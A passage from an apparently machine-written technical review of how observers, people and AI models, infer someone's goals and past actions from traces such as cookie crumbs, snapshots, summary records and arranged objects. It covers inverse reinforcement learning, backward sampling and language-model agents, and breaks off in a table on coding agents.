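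Like Deep RLSP, *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (Shao and Guo, 2024) uses a reverse policy and a reverse dynamics model. It uses them to generate paths from unfamiliar states to familiar ones, which help an agent that has seen only five expert demonstrations. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the agent scored 147 in a medium-sized maze, against 48 for a method that simulates forwards. It had the best score in all six maze tests and in four of the eight tests with walking robots. The simulated pasts were still only five steps long.

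This is easier than inferring a reward because any route to a familiar state is useful. In the mazes, Shao and Guo chose the backward actions at random to get as much variety as possible. To learn what Alice wants, the robot needs the routes she would probably have taken, so its inverse policy has to change with every new guess at her reward.

Recent projects mostly use reversed time to get more out of their training data:

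- *BiTrajDiff* (2025) generates trajectories both forwards and backwards from a recorded state, then fills in the actions and rewards with separate models.
- *RESTA* (2026) reverses expert recordings of robots, which requires no learned backward model.
- *Σ-LeWM* (2026) has a robot's world model predict backwards as an extra exercise during training and drops the backward part when the robot is in use.

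*UI-Oceanus* (2026) directly compares forward and backward prediction in agents that operate apps on a screen. Agents that first practised describing the previous screen later chose the right action 52.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for agents without such practice and 54.4% for those that practised predicting the next screen. The advantage of forward prediction isn't surprising, because the task was to choose what to do next, and the result is little evidence of how well a model could reconstruct someone's past.

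None of these projects infers a reward from a state, and Deep RLSP seems to have few direct successors. As of its last check in May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed six copies of Deep RLSP's code by other users and no changes since May 2021. The most similar method, by Chandra and colleagues, also samples histories backwards from a single state, but they designed it to model how people guess an agent's goal.

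## Reconstructing histories from a trace, in people and in models

Psychologists have studied how people make the same inference. They hypothesize that an observer who finds only what someone left behind first works out what that person probably did, and then judges the person's goal much as if the observer had watched. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger built a model of this process and compared it with people's judgements. Chandra and colleagues later found a much faster way to do the model's calculation.

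### A pile of cookie crumbs

The room is a 7-by-7 grid with up to three doors and a possible goal in each of three corners. Someone came in through a door, walked to one of the goals and dropped a pile of cookie crumbs on the way. The observer sees the room and the crumbs but not the person, and has to work out which door the person used and which goal they wanted.

For each combination of a door d and a goal g, the model computes the likelihood of the observed state:

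p(s_0 | d, g) = Σ p(s_0 | τ) · p(τ | d, g), over all trajectories τ

The factor p(τ | d, g) describes how people pursue goals. The modelled person is Boltzmann-rational, loses one point per step and makes very few mistakes, so the shortest routes get nearly all the probability. The factor p(s_0 | τ) describes how actions leave traces. Lopez-Brau and colleagues assume that the crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the path, so this factor is 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 if it doesn't.

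To see how the two factors combine, suppose a room's only door is in the top left corner, with goal A in the top right corner, goal B in the bottom left and goal C in the bottom right. The crumbs lie one step from the door, towards A. A person heading for A walks straight along the top wall, a path of 7 squares that must cross the crumbs, so the likelihood is 1/7, or 0.14. A person heading for C needs 13 squares and can set off in either direction, crossing the crumbs half the time, so the likelihood is 0.5/13, or 0.04. The direct route to B never crosses the crumbs. If all three goals were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of A is 79%. If the crumbs lay three steps along the wall, only one in eight walks to C would cross them, and the probability of A would be 94%.

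Dividing by path length favours A because A is closer, but it assumes that everyone drops exactly one pile. If crumbs fell at a small, constant rate per step, someone on a longer walk would have more chances to drop some, which would almost cancel the penalty for length. With the crumbs one step from the door, the odds on A over C would drop from 3.7:1 to about 2:1.

In the first experiment, 40 people used sliders to rate how likely each door and each goal was in 23 rooms. In some rooms the crumbs allowed only one answer, in others they favoured one answer or ruled one out, and in a few they were consistent with every answer. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the average judgements, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. People were also unsure in the rooms where the model's probabilities were spread across the possible answers.

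Lopez-Brau and colleagues also tested whether people were using a shortcut, such as choosing the goal nearest the crumbs. They trained a regression to predict the goals people favoured from surface features: the number of doors and the distances between the crumbs, the goals and the doors. On rooms it had not been trained on, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's judgements. The comparison was a little uneven, because the regression had 22 rooms to learn from, while the event model had the rules of the puzzle built in. Still, no shortcut simple enough to learn from 22 rooms seems to account for people's answers.

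Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. On average, the model gave these paths about 17,000 times the probability that a random walker would have given them. That sounds overwhelming, but a random walker is a very weak rival, and the result mainly shows that people expect others to walk fairly directly. (The drawn paths were less efficient than the model's.)

The proportions of drawn paths that used each door and reached each goal correlated at 0.89 with the slider judgements of the group in the first experiment. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people sample from a range of possible histories, since the drawings would not reflect the uncertainty in those judgements if everyone drew the single best path. But the drawings could also have varied because people disagreed about which path was best.

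In the third experiment, 40 people saw two piles of crumbs in each of 15 rooms and judged whether one or two people had been there. The model compares single paths that cross both piles with pairs of paths that account for one pile each. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a model based on surface features. With only 15 rooms, the 0.76 estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). The model and the participants differed most in rooms where the evidence moderately favoured one answer.

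### Traces in the eyes of children and monkeys

In *Traces of Our Past*, a review of this research, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) divide the task into detecting that someone was there, reconstructing what they did and explaining why. The crumb experiments did not test detection, because participants already knew that someone had been in the room. In other situations, people often have to notice a trace first. Order and small mistakes can both be clues. In one visual search task, people found block towers with slight, human-looking errors faster than perfectly aligned ones. But order suggests a person only if nothing else could have produced it. When gravity could have, people stop inferring that someone was involved and may even infer the opposite.

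Young children can match a trace to a state of mind. In *The Signature of All Things* (2020), Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed 35 children aged four to six pairs of dressers with different drawers left open, and asked which dresser someone in a particular state of mind had left that way. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner explain that such scenes can show whether a person was searching or just playing, and how well they knew where to look.

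Children also interpret missing traces. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that children consider how hard it would have been to conceal the evidence. Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate this with an upside-down cup. If the cup is full of rice, anyone who lifts it and puts it back will probably spill some grains, so a clean table suggests that nobody touched it. A clean table is very weak evidence of this if the cup holds a few large rocks instead.

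The ability to reconstruct events from their traces seems to develop gradually. In *What happened?*, Civelek, Völter and Seed (2021) showed preschoolers and capuchin monkeys two cups covered with foil. Behind a barrier, an experimenter punctured one cover while hiding a reward in the cup, and punctured the other with a stick. The child or monkey saw the cups after each event and had to work out which object had made each hole to find the reward. The preschoolers could do this, and so could the monkeys after extra experience. When the order of the two events was reversed, the three-year-olds and the monkeys did worse, but the four-year-olds still did better than chance.

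Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite field research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators but do not treat a python's track as a sign that a python is near. The monkeys also fail to infer that a leopard is near from a carcass in a tree, even after seeing leopards and carcasses together. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that knowing about other animals and physical objects may not be enough to make these inferences, because the observer also has to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

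People can apply the same reasoning to ideas. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner explain that if two toy railway tracks share a pointless detour, people suspect that one builder copied the other. A shared detour that avoids an obstacle is weaker evidence of copying, since both builders could have thought of it independently.

### Inferring a goal from a snapshot taken partway

Chandra and colleagues extend the crumb model to snapshots of an agent on its way somewhere. The observer doesn't know where the agent started or which of several goals it is heading for. In one of their worlds, gems lie behind locked doors, and the agent needs the right key to reach the gem it wants. If a snapshot shows the agent beside the green key, the agent probably wants the blue gem.

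They assume the snapshot was equally likely to be taken at any moment of the journey, so each path through the observed state gets a factor of 1 divided by its length, as in the crumb model. The remaining problem is how to sum over the paths.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues used *rejection sampling*, which simulates whole walks from a door to a goal and discards those that miss the crumbs. They drew 1,000 combinations of door and goal and 1,000 walks for each, or over 300,000 walks per goal, for a room with 49 squares. Many of these walks were wasted. In the invented room, where the crumbs are three steps from the door, seven out of eight walks to C would miss them. In a larger world, almost every walk misses the observed state.

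The new sampler produces only paths that pass through the observed state. It does this by splitting each path at s_0 into a past and a future:

p(s_0 | g) = Σ p(start) · p(past | g) · p(future | g) / (length of past + length of future)

The sum covers every past that ends in s_0 and every future that leads from s_0 to the goal. Sampling a future is easy because the sampler can simulate the agent from s_0 onwards. It samples a past by working backwards from s_0, a technique that Chandra and colleagues borrow from computer graphics. Most of the light from a lamp never reaches the camera, so rendering programs trace rays backwards from the camera until they reach a light source.

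At each backward step, the sampler chooses a state the agent could have come from. It favours states from which an agent with goal g would probably have made this move, and corrects for this preference with an *importance weight*, which is the probability of the move from the chosen state divided by the probability of choosing that state. Suppose an agent on the left square would step here with probability 0.8, and an agent on the right square would do so with probability 0.2. If the sampler picks the left square 75% of the time, the weights are 0.8/0.75 ≈ 1.07 and 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The average weight is 1, the correct total of the two probabilities. Choosing each square half the time would give the same average, but the weights would be 1.6 and 0.4, which makes the estimate noisier.

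The sampler also needs a rule for stopping, since a past could go back indefinitely. Before each further step, it randomly either stops or continues, a method known as *Russian roulette*. When it stops, it treats the current state as the start. If the chance of stopping is 1 in 10, the sampler multiplies the path's weight by 10 when it stops and by 10/9 each time it continues. These factors exactly offset the chance of stopping at any given length, so long pasts count in the right proportion even though the sampler rarely draws them.

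Chandra and colleagues imagine an observer who knows that the agent set out from a red house but not which one. A path traced backwards through the city from the observed state might never reach a red house, and one traced forwards from a red house might never reach the observed state. The sampler therefore simulates some paths forwards from possible starts and stores the states they visit. When a backward path reaches one of these states, the sampler joins the two paths.

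It also reduces the amount of planning needed. When the agent has a single goal to reach, the sampler uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to compute distances to the goal only for the states that come up. Adding irrelevant rooms to a building therefore need not make the problem harder.

### How well ten samples work

Chandra and colleagues report inferences of comparable quality from 10 samples per goal, about 30,000 times fewer than before. They measure accuracy by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows the average total variation from the new sampler's answer with 1,000 samples. In the blocks world, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and the observer has to infer the word.

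| World | Rejection sampling, 10 samples | New sampler, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two possible doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, any start | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, agent holds no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Keys, agent holds the pink key | 0.388 | 0.157 |
| Keys, agent holds the green key | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| Blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The figure of 30,000 is misleading because it compares 10 samples with the number Lopez-Brau and colleagues chose to take, not the number they needed. In the two-door grid, which reproduces their room, rejection sampling is within 0.063 of the reference after 10 samples. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so rejection sampling should match the new method in this grid with roughly 60 samples.

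The evidence for the new sampler is stronger in the harder worlds. In the blocks world, rejection sampling sometimes found no path through the observed state even after 1,000 attempts. Chandra and colleagues call their results with 10 samples near-convergent, which is fair for the grids but generous for the blocks, where the distance is still 0.36.

Using a longer run of the new sampler as the reference also favors that sampler. When the reference was 10,000 rejection samples instead, the new sampler still beat rejection sampling in the grids and the keys world, but its distance from the reference for an agent with no key rose from 0.108 to 0.410. The two references must differ by at least about 0.3 in that case. The rejection-sampling reference is probably the inaccurate one, because 10,000 samples may be too few for it to converge. In a 4-by-4 grid, where both methods had 25,000 samples,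 their likelihoods were indistinguishable.

For each of the three kinds of world, Chandra and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge snapshots, and found that their judgments correlated strongly with the sampler's answers. They left out some squares where a sensible agent would have no reason to be, such as places far from the doors when it already held a key, because repeated questions about those squares confused people. That is reasonable in a study of intuition, but the omitted cases could show how people interpret an agent that behaves oddly.

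Chandra and colleagues also tried the sampler on other problems, without collecting human judgements. In one, a hungry student is walking south beside a wall, with a Korean food truck on this side and a Lebanese one on the other. The model infers that the student has probably looked behind the wall and is now coming back, so their favourite must be the Mexican truck, which isn't there. In another, the model has to infer how fast a pole is falling from a picture that shows only its position. Rejection sampling can't do this because positions are continuous, so the team trained a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse, much as Deep RLSP does.

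### What the snapshot method gains and gives up

Unlike RLSP, the snapshot sampler has no fixed horizon and allows the agent to be partway through its journey, but it still assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to be taken at any moment. That is true if a camera takes it at random. Alice, however, chooses when to switch on her robot, and she probably doesn't do it while carrying an apple to the basket.

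The sampler also represents a narrower range of goals. It scores a list of states the agent might want to reach, rather than weights on features. Reaching the purple door can go on that list, but a preference for not breaking vases can't go on it alone, because it isn't a destination. One could list "the door, carefully" and "the door, carelessly" as separate goals, since the sampler requires only a policy and an end state for each entry. But with ten such yes-or-no preferences, every destination would need 1,024 entries. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the list, so Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling goals instead of scoring them all.

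The observer gets a probability for each candidate goal, whereas the published RLSP robots had only a single best guess. An uninformative snapshot barely changes these probabilities, so a robot could detect that it had learned little.

### Whether matching people makes an inference correct

Agreement with people is the right test for a model of human intuition, but not for a robot that serves Alice, which needs to be right about her goals.

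In the crumb experiment, the two standards largely coincide. The instructions told participants that every door was equally likely and that the person went directly to one of the goals. Under those rules, the model's answer is correct if its assumption about how crumbs fall is right. The experiment is good evidence that people can solve such puzzles, but not that the rules describe real visitors, who wander, change their minds and fetch two things on one trip. If people and the model both underestimate how much others wander, their answers will agree but be wrong.

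The correlation can also be high when people's confidence is wrong. If everyone's answers lay halfway between the model's probabilities and an even split among the three goals, people would be far too unsure, but the correlation for goals would still be 1.

A good model fit does not show that people reach their answers by reconstructing events. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues used similar models to predict what people infer about someone's actions from the praise or blame that person received. The models fit well, but they concede that participants may have used heuristic shortcuts. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point to cases where reconstruction seems unlikely. For example, people who see a messy room readily call its owner disorganised, apparently without working out what the owner did. They would be wrong about Bob, who was merely too busy to tidy up,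 and a robot that copied their intuition would make the same mistake.

Eye movements can provide more direct evidence about the process. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, Beller, Xu and colleagues asked people to use visual and auditory clues to judge which hole in a box a ball had fallen through. A model that concentrates its simulations on the most promising holes predicted both people's answers and where they looked. This supports the idea that people simulate the past selectively, at least for falling balls.

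An experimenter has to know what happened to check whether an inference is correct. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues created 20 household scenes in which one of two agents had fetched a snack or watched television. Ninety people saw the house before and after the event, heard the sounds from it, or did both. The visual clues included crumbs and open doors. On a scale where 50 means complete uncertainty and 100 means certainty about the right agent, people averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both.

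GPT-4, which received text descriptions of the scenes, averaged about 60 and 64. Overall it was nearly as accurate as people, but it often succeeded and failed on different scenes, so its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with theirs. In one scene, GPT-4 was far more accurate than people, who relied on the crumbs and neglected the sound of a long walk back from the fridge. GPT-4V, which saw the images, was close to complete uncertainty throughout and had a correlation of 0.17. A model that simulated each agent's possible paths had a correlation of 0.87.

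A system can therefore be about as accurate as people without reasoning as they do, and a model that closely predicts people's judgements will also reproduce some of their mistakes. Matching those judgements is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows the truth, but a robot's designer should prefer tests with known answers.

### AI models looking at still scenes

The task is still difficult when the observer sees more than one state. In *MARPLE*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people and models watch a step-by-step replay of a simulated household and identify, as early as possible, which agent had caused a change. People did better than both simulation methods and GPT-4, which had trouble understanding how the environment had changed. This test and the one by Wu and colleagues used models now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can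 do.

*How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025) tested four models on still images of people. GPT-4 was the best at judging what the people intended. It could recognise prayer and bullying, but none of the four recognised an intention to cheat in an exam. All four also mistook religious robes for graduation gowns, which led them to the wrong intentions. This is an easier problem than inferring a goal from an empty room, because posture and facial expression are visible.

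For *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) staged 100 short interactions, divided equally among sitting or standing, touching something, moving an object, and leaving or cleaning up a residue. After each interaction ended, three cameras recorded the scene in visible light, heat and ultraviolet for up to three minutes. Heat shows where someone has sat, and ultraviolet can reveal skin oils and sunscreen.

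The researchers gave the three images to general-purpose vision-language models without any extra training and asked what had happened 30 seconds earlier. GPT-5 named the right action in 88.4% of cases and got the action, object and material all correct in 78.3%. Gemini 3 Pro got all three right in 76.1% of cases, and LLaVA-NeXT, the weakest of the five models, did so in 58.2%. These results are strong given the lack of extra training, though the actions were simple and staged.

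A second model then tried to recreate the earlier scene as an image. Bacca and colleagues measured how well the main objects in the recreated image overlapped with the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.41 with an ordinary photograph alone, 0.57 after adding a heat image, and 0.64 after adding an ultraviolet image instead. Using all three images gave 0.57, and also giving the image model a written description of the probable event gave the best result, 0.74. The extra sensors helped, but much of the improvement came from interpreting the evidence before generating the image.

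An observer who knows how fast a handprint cools can also estimate how long ago it was left, which an apple in a basket does not allow. In the cooling model that Bacca and colleagues use, a fresh handprint is 6°C warmer than its surroundings, and the difference shrinks by about 3% per second, to 2.4°C after 30 seconds and 0.2°C after two minutes. For events 30 seconds in the past, the estimate was 27 seconds, and using it in place of the true time lowered the overlap only from 0.74 to 0.70. But the evidence soon fades, and at three minutes the overlap was down to 0.51 even with the true time.

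Crime scenes add the problem of conflicting evidence. *VeriScene* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs an alleged offence from photographs of the aftermath and two or three witness statements, at least one of them partly unreliable. The system has to link every event in its account to specific evidence. If it can't resolve a contradiction, it reports the conflicting items rather than choosing one version. A household robot could use the same rule when the state of a room conflicts with what Alice has told it.

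Both of these projects reconstruct what happened, but they don't explain why. A warm chair shows that someone sat there but not whether they were tired or waiting for a visitor. Physical detail can help an observer infer the reason. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that adding realistic physics to a model of rational agents improved its inferences about their goals and brought those inferences closer to human judgements, though the observer in that study could watch the agents move.

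Inferring reasons also requires a list of possible goals, which Lopez-Brau and Chandra and their colleagues wrote by hand. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a small set of hypotheses about what a person wants and believes, discard the implausible ones and estimate the probabilities for Bayes' rule. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds mental states to its model of the person or considers earlier events. It achieved the best results on several tests of reasoning about other minds. Those tests describe people's behaviour, so the system has more evidence than an observer who finds only crumbs. But nobody can list every possible goal in an ordinary house in advance, so an observer there would need some such source of hypotheses.

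## Learning from many states, summaries and arranged rooms

A robot will often have evidence other than a single snapshot of Alice's room. It might find a log of how long her commutes took, a box of photographs, or a pantry she has been filling for years. Each record leaves out most of what she did, and what the robot can infer depends on which part is missing.

### When only the outcome is on record

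Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, imagine a commuter who can take several routes to work, each with its own scenery. They ask whether the length of her commute can reveal which scenery she likes.

A *summary function*, σ, gives the probability of each possible record y for a path τ. For the commute, the record is the duration. If the record is the last state of the path, the problem becomes the one RLSP solves, which Shah and colleagues describe as an instance of inference from summary data. The likelihood has the same form as in the cookie-crumb model:

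p(y | θ) = Σ σ(y | τ) · p(τ | θ), over all paths τ

With several commutes on record, the observer multiplies their likelihoods.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through town takes 20 minutes and the forest and coast routes take 30 each. Alice takes her favourite route on 80% of days and each of the others on 10%. A 30-minute commute then has probability 0.9 if she prefers the forest, 0.9 if she prefers the coast, and 0.2 if she prefers the town. One such commute favours the forest over the town by 4.5 to 1, and five in a row favour it by about 1,800 to 1. But no number of 30-minute commutes can show whether she prefers the forest or the coast. Alice would have to start somewhere else to reveal that, such as a friend's house from which the two routes take different times.

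Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's test world provides this variety. An agent starts at a random cell on the edge of a grid and walks to the centre across two or three kinds of terrain, which it dislikes to different degrees. The observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps, and has to infer how much the agent dislikes each terrain.

Their exact method sums over every plausible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with path length, so on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells they left out paths of more than 12 steps. RLSP avoids this problem by merging histories that reach the same state at the same time. This works when the observation is a last state, but a summary can depend on the whole path, so merged histories may still need to be tracked separately.

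The first approximation is a *Monte Carlo* estimate. For each candidate θ, the observer works out the optimal policy, simulates 1,000 paths and averages σ(y | τ) over them. For the commute, this is the fraction of simulated journeys that take 30 minutes. The observer needs a simulator but no formula for the dynamics. If no simulated path matches the record, though, the estimate is zero, and the observer would rule out θ because of an unlucky sample. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant to the estimate, such as one divided by the number of simulations.

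Their second approximation, *approximate Bayesian computation*, also counts near misses. It simulates a full set of records, measures their discrepancy d from the real ones, and scores θ by the probability that d falls below a threshold ε:

score(θ) = p(d ≤ ε | θ)

The difference in minutes is a natural discrepancy for commutes, but it is harder to find one for rooms. A simulated room with a broken vase may differ from the real room in one object, and so may a room with a chair out of place. If d only counts the objects that differ, it treats both rooms as equally close to the real one, and the observer loses the evidence about the vase.

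In the grids where all three methods could run, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found no significant difference in how well the methods recovered the weights, and all three did better than random guessing. In one example, the likelihood determined the ratio between two terrain weights but left their overall size uncertain. A single best guess would not have shown that uncertainty.

Another test used real data from people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. The method estimated from the time each search took and whether the item was there that each pause of the eyes lasted about 260 milliseconds. Its estimates of how long people took to select an item and how often they remembered the menu's layout were less certain. The fitted model predicted 980 milliseconds for searches where the item was present, close to the measured 970, but it also predicted 3.1 eye movements per search, when people made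 2.2. The fit used only the times, and a model can reproduce a summary like this well and still be wrong about the behaviour behind it. The inferred quantities also describe people's eyes and hands more than their wishes, so the test is better evidence that the method can handle real data than that durations reveal preferences.

### Photographs without an order

Suppose the robot finds a box of photographs taken at random moments in Alice's day. It can look for a reward under which she would divide her time as the photographs show. *f-IRL* (2020) does this from states alone, without actions or their order. It models an agent that follows path τ with probability

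ρ_θ(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(r_θ(τ) / α)

Here p(τ) reflects the start state and the dynamics, r_θ(τ) is the total reward along the path, and α sets how randomly the agent behaves. These paths determine ρ_θ(s), the share of its time that the modelled agent spends in state s. The method adjusts θ to bring this close to p_E(s), the share of time the real person spends there. It can use any of a family of measures of the gap, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

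KL = Σ p_E(s) · ln( p_E(s) / ρ_θ(s) ), summing over states s

For a reward that is linear in features, gradient descent on this divergence changes the weights in proportion to a covariance over paths drawn from the current model:

change in θ ∝ cov( Σ p_E(s_t) / ρ_θ(s_t), Σ f(s_t) )

The first sum is large for paths through states that Alice visits more often than the model does. The second sum is the path's feature total. Features that tend to occur on paths with a large first sum gain weight.

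In the simplest case, each path is a single state and each place has its own weight. Suppose Alice is at her desk in 60% of the photographs, at the window in 30% and at the door in 10%, while the current model puts her in each place a third of the time. The covariances are then +0.27 for the desk, −0.03 for the window and −0.23 for the door. With α = 1, the search settles when the desk's weight exceeds the door's by ln 6, or about 1.8, because the model then puts Alice at the desk six times as often as at the door, as in the photographs.

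Modelling longer paths helps separate the places Alice values from those she only passes through. If she has to cross a corridor to reach her desk, a reward for being at the desk also explains why she crosses the corridor, so the corridor needs no reward of its own. A method that ignores history, such as AverageFeatures, would assign the corridor a reward anyway.

If the box holds one photograph, p_E is 1 at s_0 and 0 everywhere else, and the divergence reduces to −ln ρ_θ(s_0). Minimising it means maximising the chance that a randomly timed photograph would show s_0, which is much the same likelihood that Chandra and colleagues compute for snapshots. The degenerate reward, which is given only for being in s_0, would fit this photograph best. It would fit a varied collection badly, because an Alice who stayed in s_0 would almost never appear in the other states. Extra states can therefore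 help rule out such rewards, a task RLSP leaves to hand-picked features. But the extra states have to be informative. Fifty photographs from the same minute add little to one, and Deep RLSP often did no better with 50 states from an expert's runs than with 10.

Having more photographs doesn't make up for not knowing the order in which they were taken. Suppose they show the apple basket with none, one, two and three apples equally often. Alice may be filling the basket or emptying it, and a thousand more undated photographs wouldn't settle which, though two dated ones could. Knowing the order matters less when a change can happen in only one direction, since a photograph of a whole vase must be older than one of the same vase in pieces.

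Burnwal and colleagues note that matching the states a person visits does not guarantee similar behaviour. Many methods therefore match pairs of successive states. The adversarial version works like GAIL but compares only these transitions. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) explains that other methods fill in the missing actions. Some learn which action leads from one state to the next. Others invent a set of hidden actions, then use a few trials to match them to real ones.

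That work addresses the case where a robot cannot perform the transitions it is meant to copy. For example, a robot on wheels cannot step over a toy on the floor as Alice does. The method uses the robot's own experience to estimate which transitions are feasible for it, and gives the others less influence. This problem does not arise when the robot only has to infer Alice's goals, provided it models her movements rather than its own.

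Longer sequences can show preferences that no single state shows. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) considers tasks such as assembly, where the robot must complete every subgoal in the order shown, though perhaps at a different speed. The finished object may look the same whatever the order, so a reward based only on the present state is not enough. The paper's reward depends on everything the robot has observed so far.

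Recent imitation methods often don't infer why the expert visited a state. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) measures how far each of the policy's states is from the nearest expert states in a learned representation, and trains the policy to reduce the average logarithm of that distance. This is a sensible way to copy someone when there are many expert states, but with only one it would reward the robot only for being close to s_0, mistakenly treating the observed state as a goal.

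### Reading the rule from a shelf

A single state can provide many pieces of evidence if it contains arranged objects. A pantry may hold thirty objects, and somebody chose a place for each. *ConSOR* (2023) studies a robot given a partly filled pantry, perhaps sorted by meal type, and a set of objects still to put away. The robot gets no instructions. Several schemes could apply to the same objects, so it has to infer the right one from those already in place.

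Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) introduced a larger test, PARSEC, in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. They had 72 online workers arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, dressers, bathroom cabinets and display shelves. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one environment. To create a test case, the researchers removed some objects from one arrangement. The robot saw what was left, along with the same person's other five arrangements, and had to put the missing objects back.

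Their own method, ContextSortLM, uses a language model in three stages:

1. It writes placement rules for each of the five earlier arrangements.
2. It merges the rules into one structured list, which can give an object several acceptable places. If the peanut butter was on two different shelves, both stay on the list.
3. It receives this list and the current scene, written as a series of pick-and-place commands in code, and continues the code to place the remaining objects.

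The table compares it with six earlier methods. Accuracy is the share of objects that a method put on the same surface as the user did.

| Method | Evidence | Accuracy, familiar environments | Accuracy, new kinds of environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | five earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without questions to the user | five earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.53 | 0.53 |
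| TidyBot-Random | one earlier arrangement | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | current scene | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| CF | earlier arrangements | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | earlier arrangements | 0.28 | n/a |
| CF+ | earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.23 | n/a |

Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that robots should combine earlier arrangements with the current scene. The table supports this only weakly. The top three methods all use a June 2023 version of GPT-4, while CF+, which combines both sources, comes last. GPT-4's general knowledge of households may explain more of the ranking than the choice of evidence.

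An accuracy of 0.59 also understates how acceptable the results were, since people don't always put things in the same place. The researchers asked 108 raters whether each result perfectly matched the user's preferences. For ContextSortLM, 61% said yes in environments with several kinds of surface, and about 40% said yes for plain shelves. APRICOT did slightly better on plain shelves but got only 7% in the mixed environments, where it tended to crowd similar objects together. But the raters were strangers reading the same arrangements, so they could not know what the user would have minded.

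ContextSortLM has no dynamics, no horizon and no model of Alice's effort, and a rough calculation shows why it can often do without them. Suppose four tins stand on one shelf and four jars on another. If each object had landed on either shelf at random, only two of the 256 possible arrangements would separate the tins from the jars. That is a chance of 1 in 128, whatever order Alice put the objects down in. The evidence is weaker if the robot would also have counted sorting by colour, size or expiry date as a pattern. With 20 such rules, the chance that at least one fits by accident could be as high as 1 in 6, so a second arrangement by the same person is very useful.

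A robot can infer a person's goal from the pattern of objects alone when the person placed them deliberately and the robot's job is to place more of them. This fails when the evidence is something missing, such as the battery Alice used up on the toy train, which leaves no pattern. It also fails when the pattern would have formed without anyone arranging it, like apples lying in a ring under a tree.

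Mistakes are another reason to consider how an arrangement arose. Ramachandruni and Chernova acknowledge that ContextSortLM may infer a false rule from a coffee mug left in the fridge by mistake. A simulation with a Boltzmann-rational Alice could treat the mug as a slip, because leaving it there lowers her reward only slightly.

The same pattern can also have more than one explanation. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons for a placement: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, coherence of meaning, and what common sense considers appropriate. It turns them into costs for a planner that searches for a good arrangement. Suppose Alice keeps her mugs beside the kettle. If she does this for convenience, the tea bags belong there too, but if she is keeping drinking vessels together, the wine glasses do. A robot can't tell which reason is right from the mugs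 alone, but if it considers both, it can check where she keeps the tea bags and the wine glasses.

### Files and code as evidence

Folders on a computer can be arranged like shelves, and agents built on language models can read their contents. *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that files research papers into a user's own folders. Folder names are often private shorthand, so the agent inspects the papers already inside. Its first choice of folder was right 61% of the time, compared with 39% before, and for folders organised by such things as venue or year the figure rose from 9% to 50%. The agent also learns from filings that the user has rejected, so some of its evidence comes from outside the folders. In one task from *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), an agent has to fill in the third week of a safety audit by finding the format in the first two weeks' sheets.

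Inferring a person's habits from a whole computer is harder. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more than 2,000 files, divided among three user profiles. The agents had to answer questions about preferences and routines, such as how to plan a particular afternoon, and the best system got 48.3% right. Some files, such as calendars and messages, state plans outright, which makes the task easier than working from traces alone. But each profile combines files from several real people, whose habits may not fit together even after the researchers removed obvious conflicts.

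Code gives researchers more control, because they can change one past decision and leave the rest alone. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add a function to a small task-management program. Each of six design choices had two working solutions, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. For each choice, all the agents preferred the same solution when the code contained no examples. When all six existing files used the other solution, the agents switched to it in 359 of 360 runs.

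The next table shows what happened when the files did not all use the same solution. "Local" files handle tasks, as the new function does, and "sibling" files handle projects. In every row, the remaining files use the baseline solution.

| Files that use the alternative | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| 1 of 3 local files | 21% |
| 2 of 3 local files | 49% |
| all 3 local files | 96% |
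| all 3 sibling files | 4% |

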